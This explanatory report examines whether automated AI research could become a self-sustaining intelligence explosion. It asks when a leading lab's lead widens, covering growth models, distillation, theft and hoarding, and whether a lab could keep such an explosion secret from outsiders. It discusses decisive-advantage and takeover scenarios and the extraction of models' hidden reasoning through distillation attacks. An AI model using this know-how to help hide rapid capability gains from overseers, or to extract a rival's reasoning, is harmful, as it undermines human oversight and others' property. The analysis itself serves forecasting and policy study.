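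Tadepalli examines tasks that AI can't do at all. He objects that the standard equation lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done. AI does some of them, and people concentrate on the rest.

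Tasks that AI hasn't automated limit how much it can speed up research. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well tasks can replace one another, automating half of them raises research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour, and automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. If tasks can't replace one another at all, the limits are twofold and tenfold. So how much a few unautomated tasks hold back research depends on whether people can work around them.

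In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough and the compute needed to run it to fall quickly enough. Otherwise, a fixed stock of chips supplies too little labour for all the tasks AI has taken over. Tadepalli expressed each requirement as a ratio that has to be above 1.

For the first requirement, Tadepalli used the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. The longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. His ratio for this requirement is 3.45, well above 1.

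The second ratio is only 1.07. Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The growth rates behind the 2.5 figure differ by more than a factor of ten between estimates, so the ratio could easily be below 1. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both requirements held in 49% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

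Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out experiment compute, which could prevent one, and an AI with far better research judgement than any person, which could make one more likely. It also never reaches full automation, where most other models start. But the model does identify a useful sign to watch, which is how quickly existing abilities get cheaper. This is a better guide to whether the loop will sustain itself than impressive new abilities are.

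### Where does the loop stand in 2026?

AI companies report that they are quickly automating their own research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic has also divided its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time. The share that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

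OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, this one must have started at 1% or less. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research has become. Outsiders depend mostly on surveys to estimate the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic survey in which staff estimated about four times. Cunningham and colleagues think the Anthropic estimate is very likely too high. People can misjudge their own speed, and a study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI tools made them slower.

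Cunningham and colleagues used these figures to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or compute. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and multiplied three quantities:

- The returns to research effort are about 1, because the efficiency of AI training and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
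- A 1% improvement in training efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
- Each additional point on the index makes research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured directly.

The product reaches the threshold if one extra point makes research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If Anthropic's staff really had become four times as productive over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would have meant about 4% per point.

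The calculation suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but it is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues took the threefold yearly gain from a 2024 estimate that covers only the main stage of training. They also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all stages. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough to reach it. But the recent surge in AI coding means research inputs may be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. Productivity gains on engineering tasks also overstate the gain in research as a whole, because research needs chips as well as people.

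The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each new point is probably increasing. An AI that can't finish a research task saves little time, but a slight improvement that lets it finish may save days. Chan and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the calculation, think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say only that their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. This more cautious statement fits the evidence better, since nobody has measured how quickly the benefit is rising.

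A research loop below the threshold can still contribute to acceleration if better AI keeps attracting money for more chips, as in the investment boom that Hall described. In an extended version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of the research loop and these financial loops, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. With a fourfold productivity gain, the research loop alone has a strength of about 0.56. The financial loops are slower because chips and data centers take time to build.

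Companies could settle much of this question by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on spending on AI researchers. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the lower ones, because an AI could build its own successor and still find each further improvement harder than the last.

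## When does the leader's gap over its rivals widen?

Faster AI progress does not by itself put one company further ahead, because its rivals may speed up too. There are also two ways to measure a lead, and it can grow by one measure while it stays the same or shrinks by the other. The clock-time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at a given moment.

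Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, uses the Tour de France to illustrate the difference between a lead in distance and a lead in time. When the riders reach a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows even if they all pedal equally hard. Two riders who are 30 seconds apart are 250 meters apart at 30 km/h and 500 meters apart at 60 km/h, but the second still passes each tree 30 seconds after the first. The example was about countries that adopt AI at different times, but the same arithmetic applies to AI companies.

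### Two identical teams, three months apart

Suppose two companies have the same staff, chips and methods and share nothing with each other, but one started three months earlier. The follower always reaches each capability level three months after the leader, but how the capability gap between them changes depends on the growth law.

If capability doubles every four months, roughly as METR's longest time horizon has done since 2023, a leader with a three-month head start is always 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as the follower. This is the case where p, the exponent in the growth equation, equals 1. If p is 0.5, the ratio shrinks over time, from about 1.8 one year after the leader started to 1.3 after two years and 1.1 after five.

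If p is above 1, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows. With a p of 1.5, capability in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date, the blow-up point. When the leader is T months from its blow-up point, the follower is T + 3 months from its own, and the leader is ((T + 3)/T)² times as capable.

| Time until the leader's blow-up point | Leader's next doubling takes | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
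|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.5 months | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | 27 days | 4 times |
| 1 month | 9 days | 16 times |

If capability means the amount of AI research a team can do per chip, then a month before the blow-up point the leader does 16 times as much research per chip as the follower, which is still only three months behind.

Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Davidson argues similarly in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that accelerating growth keeps widening a country's initial economic lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger view, the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters believe that once AI does all AI research, any gap "could only grow over time", so even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

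If two teams are identical, the ratio of their capabilities keeps growing when p is above 1 and shrinks when p is below 1, but the leader's lead in time does not grow in either case. A follower three months behind will have today's best system in three months. It could still lose if the leader's temporary advantage is enough to stop it before then.

The equation also has to fail before the blow-up point, because capability would soon have to double in less than a second. Real rounds of improvement can't get that short. Today, two companies three months apart may be only one training run apart. Once the rounds stop shrinking, growth can settle into a fast exponential, as Ord expects, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's then stops rising. With a three-month lead, the leader stays 8 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles once a month, and 64 times as capable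 if it doubles twice a month.

Growth must also slow eventually. Ord lists ceilings that could stop it, such as the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and a lack of training data for some skills. The leader would reach such a ceiling first, and an identical follower would reach it three months later. A gap that had grown to 64-fold would then disappear.

The capability gap also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A player who is 1.7 times as strong as another wins about 63% of their games, ignoring draws, and has an Elo rating about 90 points higher. If both players double their strength every four months, the difference in strength keeps growing, but the difference in Elo stays at about 90 points. The clock-time lead is about three months on either scale, so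 it is easier to compare over time.

If Cunningham and colleagues are right that the research loop is not yet self-sustaining, much of the progress still comes from growing budgets and chip supplies. Today's leading companies would then be closer to the steady-ratio case than to the one with a blow-up point.

### When most ideas are public

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that even if AI progressed gradually, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. Kokotajlo thought a 30-year technological lead had probably been enough during the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast. Companies often have leads of that length. He also expected the leader to keep or extend its lead, because it could hoard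 its ideas, attract talent and investment, and learn from more users.

He withdrew the argument in January 2021, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. In his model, projects discover ideas and either publish them or keep them secret, and the more ideas a project can use, the faster it progresses. If one project has 100 secret ideas and another has 10, the first is 90 ideas ahead. The second project needs three years to close that gap at 30 ideas a year, but less than four months at 300 a year.

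If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader keeps its full lead in time when progress speeds up. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they are still three seconds apart on the highway. He thought it more realistic that a leader would find perhaps 10% of its new ideas itself and get the other 90% from public discoveries. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars and providing 90% of the first car's acceleration. The first car then gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time.

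Suppose that, after the tenfold speedup, everyone can use 300 new public ideas a year and the leader finds 30 more of its own. After one year, its lead has grown from 90 ideas to 120, but 120 ideas equal only 0.4 years of public progress. A three-year lead would take 900 ideas, and a leader that started with 90 and gained 30 a year would need 27 years to get there. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard for such a leader as it would have been in the twentieth century to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one.

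The leader's long-run lead depends on the share of its new ideas that it finds itself. Suppose the pace of public discovery doubles every year and the follower has only public ideas. If the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself, it eventually has about 1.11 times as many ideas as the follower. That is a lead of about two months, the time the follower needs to grow by that much. With a share of 30%, the lead settles at about six months, and with 50% at one year. The initial lead makes no difference in the long run. For example, a leader that starts three years ahead with a share of 10% is only about one year ahead after three years.

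Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a corporation a decisive advantage. This was his judgement, not a result of the model. He was also puzzled that the model made sudden shifts of power look so difficult, since there have been many in history.

One reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". His correction is about the lead in time, but a leader with 120 secret ideas may well be more dangerous than one with 90, even if its rivals can catch up sooner. Another reader pointed out that ideas get harder to find in each field separately. Companies that start with different strengths may each progress quickly in a different area, so that none leads in everything and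 no single number describes the lead.

### What can lengthen the lead in time?

The leader's clock-time lead grows if the leader progresses faster from a given level than the follower will when it reaches that level. The simplest reason this could happen is that the leader has more computing power. Suppose two teams start level and share nothing, but one always has twice as many chips. If doubling the research workforce makes progress only 1.4 times as fast because of duplicated effort, the team with fewer chips takes 1.4 times as long to reach any given level. This holds for every value of p.

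After 12 months, the better-equipped team has reached a level that the other team will need 17 months to reach, so it leads by five months. After two years, it leads by ten months. If the leader's capability doubles every four months, it is 1.8 times as capable as the follower after one year and 3.4 times after two. Unlike a head start between identical teams, this lead grows even without an explosion, as long as the follower can't buy more chips.

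When teams are unequal, the lag also depends on whether it is measured backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, or forward, as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading country and a rival under limits on AI development, uses the backward measure, which makes a slower rival look closer than it is. In the example above, the follower after 12 months is where the leader was three and a half months earlier, but it needs five more months to reach the leader's present level.

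*Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by copying the leader's advances. Copying stops if the follower overtakes the leader, because it then has nothing left to copy. Copying therefore affects how long the follower takes to catch up, while the leader stays ahead by maintaining its own speed. Even without copying, a leader that slowed to half speed would lose a six-month lead to an otherwise identical rival within a year.

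A leader can use its newest system in its own research before anyone else has one like it, but this alone does not widen its lead. An otherwise identical follower three months behind will eventually have equally good AI researchers and will then progress as fast as the leader did with them, so the gap stays at three months. The gap widens only if the leader has something the follower will still lack when it reaches the same level, such as more chips to run the AI researchers on or better data from users.

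Private AI researchers matter more when the leader currently depends on public ideas. If they raise the share of new ideas that the leader finds itself from 10% to 50%, the lead in the earlier example eventually settles at one year instead of two months. At 90%, it settles at about 3.3 years. This requires the follower to keep relying on public ideas. If the follower builds its own private AI workforce, the leader keeps whatever lead it has at that point.

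A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to leak much less once AIs do the research, because no human employee would know them. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. A small nation would still need a way to get that head start, and it would be unlikely to have more chips than the United States or China.

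### How can several shrinking gaps grow together?

A company or country with better AI can also earn more money with it, buy more hardware and learn from wider use. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled these effects for the research organization RAND. His model describes three gaps between two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The technology gap T is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap D is the difference in how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap H is the difference in the infrastructure available to run it. All three are logarithms, so a gap of 0.1 means the leader has about 10% more, and a gap of 0.7 means it has about twice as much.

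After the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps change each year by these amounts:

- **Technology gap:** a × T + b × D
- **Deployment gap:** c × T + d × D, with a deduction if D is larger than H
- **Hardware gap:** e × Y + g × H, where Y is the gap in income

The numbers a, d and g describe how each gap would change if the others didn't affect it. A negative value means the gap would shrink, for example because the follower imitates the leader or invests to catch up. The other numbers describe how the gaps affect each other. Wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve the technology (b), better technology is easier to deploy (c), and higher income pays for more hardware (e). If hardware is scarce, only the deployment that the hardware can support improves the technology.

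When there is enough hardware, the technology and deployment gaps shrink towards zero if a + d is negative and a × d is larger than b × c. Otherwise they eventually grow. The second condition means that the forces closing the two gaps must be stronger than the forces that make each gap widen the other.

Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so that each gap alone would shrink by 20% a year, and b and c are both 0.3. Then a × d is 0.04 and b × c is 0.09, so the condition fails. If both gaps start at 10%, each loses two percentage points in the first year but gains three from the other, so both grow to 11%. After two years they are 12.1%. If b and c were 0.1 instead, each gap would gain only one point in the first year and shrink to 9%.

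The leader's technology gap can shrink at first and widen later. If the leader starts with a technology gap of 10% and no deployment gap, the technology gap falls to 8% after one year and 7.3% after two. It hardly changes in the third year, then starts to rise, and passes 10% again in the eighth. The deployment gap grows from zero to 6% over the first three years, so anyone who looked only at the technology during that time would wrongly conclude that the follower was catching up.

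Sytsma calls this loop between deployment and technology a development flywheel. It requires no recursive self-improvement, since the technology gap would close on its own. A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel but can start another loop. In this second loop, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, deploys more AI, improves its technology through use, and earns still more. The gaps then grow if b × e is larger than a × (g + e).

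For example, suppose a and g are −0.2 and b is 0.9, which is near the top of the range Sytsma considered. The gaps then grow if e is above about 0.036. By his conversion, that corresponds to spending roughly an extra 3.6% of GDP on AI infrastructure every year. He put global spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 at a few tenths of a percent of world GDP. If other capital, such as factories, builds up slowly, the income gap grows more slowly, but in his model this can't stop a technology gap that is already growing.

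### What RAND's simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with coefficients drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let capital adjust quickly or slowly. The gap closed in about 21% of the runs. In about half (2,024 runs), the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap grew more slowly, and the leader's income was on average about 30% higher after 20 years.

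A longer head start mostly affected how large the gap became. When capital adjusted quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 62% of runs with a 24-month head start. The share of runs in which the gap closed stayed near 20%. This fits the mathematics, in which the conditions for growth depend on the coefficients and not on the size of the initial lead.

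These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. He drew *a* from −0.30 to 0.50, and about five-eighths of the draws were positive. A positive value means that better AI widens the technology gap directly, as in an intelligence explosion. With the ranges he chose for the other coefficients, every run with a positive value had to diverge. About four-fifths of all runs diverged, but that is mostly a result of the range he chose for *a* and can't be used to estimate how likely divergence is.

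Few runs reached a 100-fold gap without this assumption. Of the 2,024 runs that reached one, 1,942 had a positive *a*. The other 82 got there through the hardware loop (80 runs) or the development flywheel (two runs). About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs had a negative *a*, and only about 5% of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with nearly 80% of the others. Deployment and investment can produce a runaway lead by themselves in this model, but they rarely do so within 20 years.

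The upper limit of 0.50 is partly guesswork. Sytsma started from an estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumed that automating AI research would quadruple this rate, that half of the extra progress would improve technology in general, and that the leader would keep a quarter of that after its ideas had spread. Multiplying 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 gives about 0.53, which he rounded down. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2, and far fewer of the runs would have had a positive a.

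Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader's income is five times its own. The most effective response combined restrictions on the leader's hardware with measures that slowed its research and investment. In its strongest form, this response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs where a was not positive, but in only 12% of those where it was. When the follower used the same measures earlier, soon after the gap appeared, it prevented a 100-fold gap in about 25% of the runs with a positive a.

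The model is about economies, and its results don't carry over directly to AI laboratories. Two laboratories in the same country can buy chips from the same supplier, hire each other's staff and raise money from the same investors. Sytsma based his rates for closing gaps on evidence such as how fast research loses its value and how fast smartphones spread. His fastest rate for technology halves the gap in a little over two years. If the gaps in technology and deployment between two laboratories each halved every six months, a and d would both be about −1.4, and a × d would be about 1.9. Even the strongest links he considered, with b and c at 1, would then be too weak to keep the flywheel going.

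The equations also keep the same coefficients however large the gap becomes. A follower that is far behind may find it easier to catch up, because it has more to copy. Sytsma notes that adding this effect would make lasting growth less common and generally turn an unlimited gap into a very large but finite one. But AI companies can reinvest much faster than countries, so a hardware loop between laboratories could be stronger than the one in his simulations.

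### Closed laboratories and shared progress

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models research groups more directly. Its reproduction number, which plays a similar role to Fermi's k, compares how much a small improvement boosts later research with how much harder the next improvement becomes. Only the part of the boost that remains after testing, integration and training counts. If the number is above 1, a small advantage grows from one development cycle to the next.

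The length of the cycle limits how fast a small advantage can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the advantage takes at least about ten months to double, however much the company spends. Shortening the cycle to 3.6 months would cut the minimum doubling time to about six months. In the simplest version of the model, more money or chips make research faster without changing the reproduction number, so a company can move very quickly without being in a self-amplifying loop.

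Burtsev calculated how long AI would take to go from broad human-level ability to superintelligence. He placed these levels at 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the limit of the current approach. With moderate feedback, the transition took 11.8 years, and an identical rival six months behind would be only slightly less capable for most of that time. With the strongest feedback he tried, it took 0.45 years, so the leader would reach superintelligence just before the same rival reached human-level ability. Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to show different kinds of behavior, since nobody has measured the real ones.

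In both cases the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 as research approaches its limit. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another round of acceleration. If the follower didn't know about the new approach, it would stay near the old limit while the leader advanced, and the six-month lag would grow.

Burtsev's equations also cover research groups that learn from one another. Suppose two identical laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.8, so an improvement in either would fade without help from the other, and each laboratory's advances help the other with a strength of 0.3. An improvement that both laboratories have then has a reproduction number of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so learning from each other makes their joint progress accelerate. It also keeps them close together, because an advantage that only one laboratory has has a reproduction number of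 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and fades as the other catches up.

In this example, the leader's advantage grows only if its internal number minus the transfer is above 1. A laboratory with an internal number of 1.2 would meet this condition if it gave away 0.1, but not if it gave away 0.3, even though its own research loop is above the threshold.

Burtsev simulated three research environments starting in 2026. In the closed one, the leading laboratory starts with an internal reproduction number of 1.00, two others start below 1, and little knowledge passes between them. In the open one, all three groups are below 1 but learn a great deal from each other. In the global one, competing blocs spend more on research but take longer to absorb each other's advances.

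| Environment | Research effort | Development cycle | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 13.4 |

In the closed environment, the leader's gap over the other laboratories gradually widens as gains from its stronger internal loop add up over many cycles. This environment is also the slowest of the three to reach superintelligence. The open network gets there almost four years earlier, even with less research effort and a longer development cycle, which supports Hanson's view that sharing can matter more than what one team does by itself.

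All the strategic settings are illustrative, including how much the laboratories learn from each other, and different settings could reverse the order. The times are for the first laboratory to get there and don't show how far behind the second one is. A real laboratory could have a number above 1.00 and pull away faster, or it could lose so many of its advances to rivals that it never pulls away.

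## Can the leader keep its advances from rivals?

Burtsev, Sytsma and Kokotajlo all had to guess how much of a leader's progress reaches its rivals. Sytsma points out that Britain lost its lead in machinery despite trying to protect it, and that American dominance in semiconductors faded too. But those leads took decades to disappear, and an AI company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might need to protect its lead for only a few months.

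How much a rival gains depends on what it obtains. If it learns an idea, it still has to run experiments and pay for training. Having the code saves it some of the engineering. A copy of the trained model gives it the whole capability immediately. A rival that gets none of these may still reproduce the capability by training its own model on answers from the leader's model.

### Ideas and the people who know them

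Publication spreads ideas fastest, because every rival can read them on the same day. Leading companies have become more careful about what they publish. OpenAI published little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering). But in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 and published its method and the trained model.

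Large companies can read such publications too, so Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that copying ideas is unlikely to make up for a large gap in computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu together, and it would keep that advantage if all three adopted the same technique.

Staff who change jobs take ideas and unpublished experience with them, such as which experiments failed. Non-disclosure agreements only partly prevent this. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other competitors for a new laboratory, which released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Muse Spark scores 154.6 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Llama 4 Scout, one of Meta's models from April 2025, scores 130.5. Meta also spent heavily on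 chips, so the new staff don't account for all of the improvement. People often move to the leader too. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

A rival can also work out an advance for itself, which is easier once it knows the advance is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had shared limited information. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. GPT-4, which came out before o1, took longer to match. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before a model that anyone can download did so.

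Even a rival that understood an advance on the day of its release would need time to train a model that uses it. Epoch AI assumes three months for this, during which the leader makes further progress. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying saves them only part of the research.

### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, developers train one model on the output of another. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities, even if its developers never see the first model's code. DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on the output of its own model, R1. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (learned numbers) at a time, scored 79.8% on math competition problems. The trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored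 28.9%.

Distillation takes surprisingly little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. It guesses that distillation lets a company match a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Good reasoning usually also requires large-scale training by trial and error.

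Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude against its rules. By October 2026, it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). These figures come from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders can't easily check them.

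In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI strategy and said it had made the companies' development faster and cheaper. They also said Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and K3 appeared in mid-July, so if this is true, an advance reached a rival's product in about five weeks.

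Parts of the agencies' account can't be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Moonshot has denied that it develops its models through distillation.

Some abilities are harder to copy by training on a rival's answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks and found it better than an earlier open model but far behind the leading US models (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). One possible reason is that US companies train their models to refuse many such requests, which leaves rivals with fewer answers to train on.

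The leaders can also make distillation harder. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a model's hidden reasoning is especially valuable as training data because it contains information the final answer leaves out. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attempts to recover this reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards. Anthropic said on 12 October that its new measures had cut the volume of harvested data by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

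However, a company can't close this channel alone if its competitors sell models that are nearly as good. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes a report that the two companies turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its defences. The report is based mostly on anonymous sources, and nobody has published evidence confirming it. A leader far ahead of everyone else would be better protected, because rivals would have no equally good model to turn to.

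### Leaks and theft

A rival that stole the leader's trained model could catch up almost immediately. It would have the model's full capability as soon as it ran the model on its own chips, even if it didn't understand how the model worked. The rival would still have to build the next model itself, perhaps without the leader's training data and code. But it could use the stolen model to do research, without paying for access or being monitored by the leader.

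Stolen documents and code save a rival less work than a stolen model would. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Such information can help a rival build better data centers, but it still has to train a model in them. Trained models have also leaked. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later anyone could find it on the internet. A successful theft might never become public, since the thief and the victim could both have reasons to keep quiet.

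### The fast follower

Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study on compute bottlenecks, questioned the common expectation that the first company to automate AI research will keep its lead. Suppose a leader spends $5 billion on research to build a second model using its first, and another $5 billion to build a third using the second. If it then sells access to the third model, a rival could use that model to build a fourth. The rival might even take the lead, having spent far less than the leader's $10 billion.

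Rivals may already be using a leader's models to advance their own AI research. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and advance its research on model design, as well as collecting Claude's answers as training data. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Such a ban is hard to enforce because fixing code that trains a model looks much like other programming.

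But a rival with access to a model can do less with it than the model's owner can. If the leader makes the fourth model by training the third one further, the rival has to build something like the third before it can do the same, and it needs enough chips. The leader also had the third model first, probably for months before selling access to it, and could use it as much as it liked. Whitfill's argument therefore better explains how a rival could stay close behind at low cost than how one would overtake the leader.

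### What would hoarding cost?

One reply to Whitfill is that the leader will keep its best model for its own research. It could sell a weaker model, a specialized one, or only the products its AI designs. It could also choose its customers. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software vulnerabilities before the public could use the model (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

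Competition limits how long a company can withhold its best models without losing revenue. In the first months of 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A company that sold only models six months behind the best would therefore be offering something worse than customers could download for free. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that recent open models can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue.

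On the other hand, the best model may earn less extra revenue than its abilities suggest. Most corporate AI work doesn't require the smartest model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In July 2026, open-weight Chinese models took the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter's figures are a little misleading because most people who use Claude do so without OpenRouter. Still, if most customers are satisfied with a cheaper model, the leader loses less revenue by withholding its best one.

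The decision also depends on chips, since a chip used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time. If an hour of AI research is worth more to a company than the fee for an hour of service, the company should use the chip for research, provided it can still pay its bills. An hour of research becomes more valuable as AI researchers get better, so companies should have more reason to keep chips for their own use.

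Secrecy may also make it harder for a company to hire and keep researchers, because they like their work to be known and may not want to join a company that appears to be behind. If the company tells only a few employees about its best results, the others can't build on them, which slows research. An employee who leaves for a rival can still take the secret with them. High pay can reduce these problems, and automation would reduce them further.

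A hidden model also gets less outside scrutiny. Customers find faults that a company's own staff miss, which was one of Hanson's reasons for doubting isolated teams. A company can still let government experts test the model for safety without selling it. If it tells nobody, its government may learn of a dangerous capability only after somebody has used it.

### Could an intelligence explosion stay secret?

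Companies have kept important models to themselves for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Testers and partners knew about it earlier, but most of the world had little idea how good it was. An intelligence explosion that took less than seven months could finish within a similar period of secrecy.

Outsiders can see large data centers and estimate how much power they use, but they cannot tell whether a data center is running AI researchers or serving customers. A company that moved many chips from serving customers to research might have to raise prices or limit use. Its customers would notice, but they would not know the reason, because a chip shortage has the same effect.

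Using the AI outside the company would leave clearer traces. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had already announced what Mythos could do, but if it hadn't, security experts would probably have started looking for an explanation. Rivals would not see this kind of evidence if the AI worked only on improving itself.

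New products could also reveal the leader's advances. Suppose a company releases a model every eight weeks, and its internal capability doubles every sixteen. Each release is about 1.4 times as capable as the last. If internal capability starts doubling every two weeks, the next release will be 16 times as capable, unless the company holds it back. Everyone else could then see a sudden jump, even if progress looked gradual to the company's staff.

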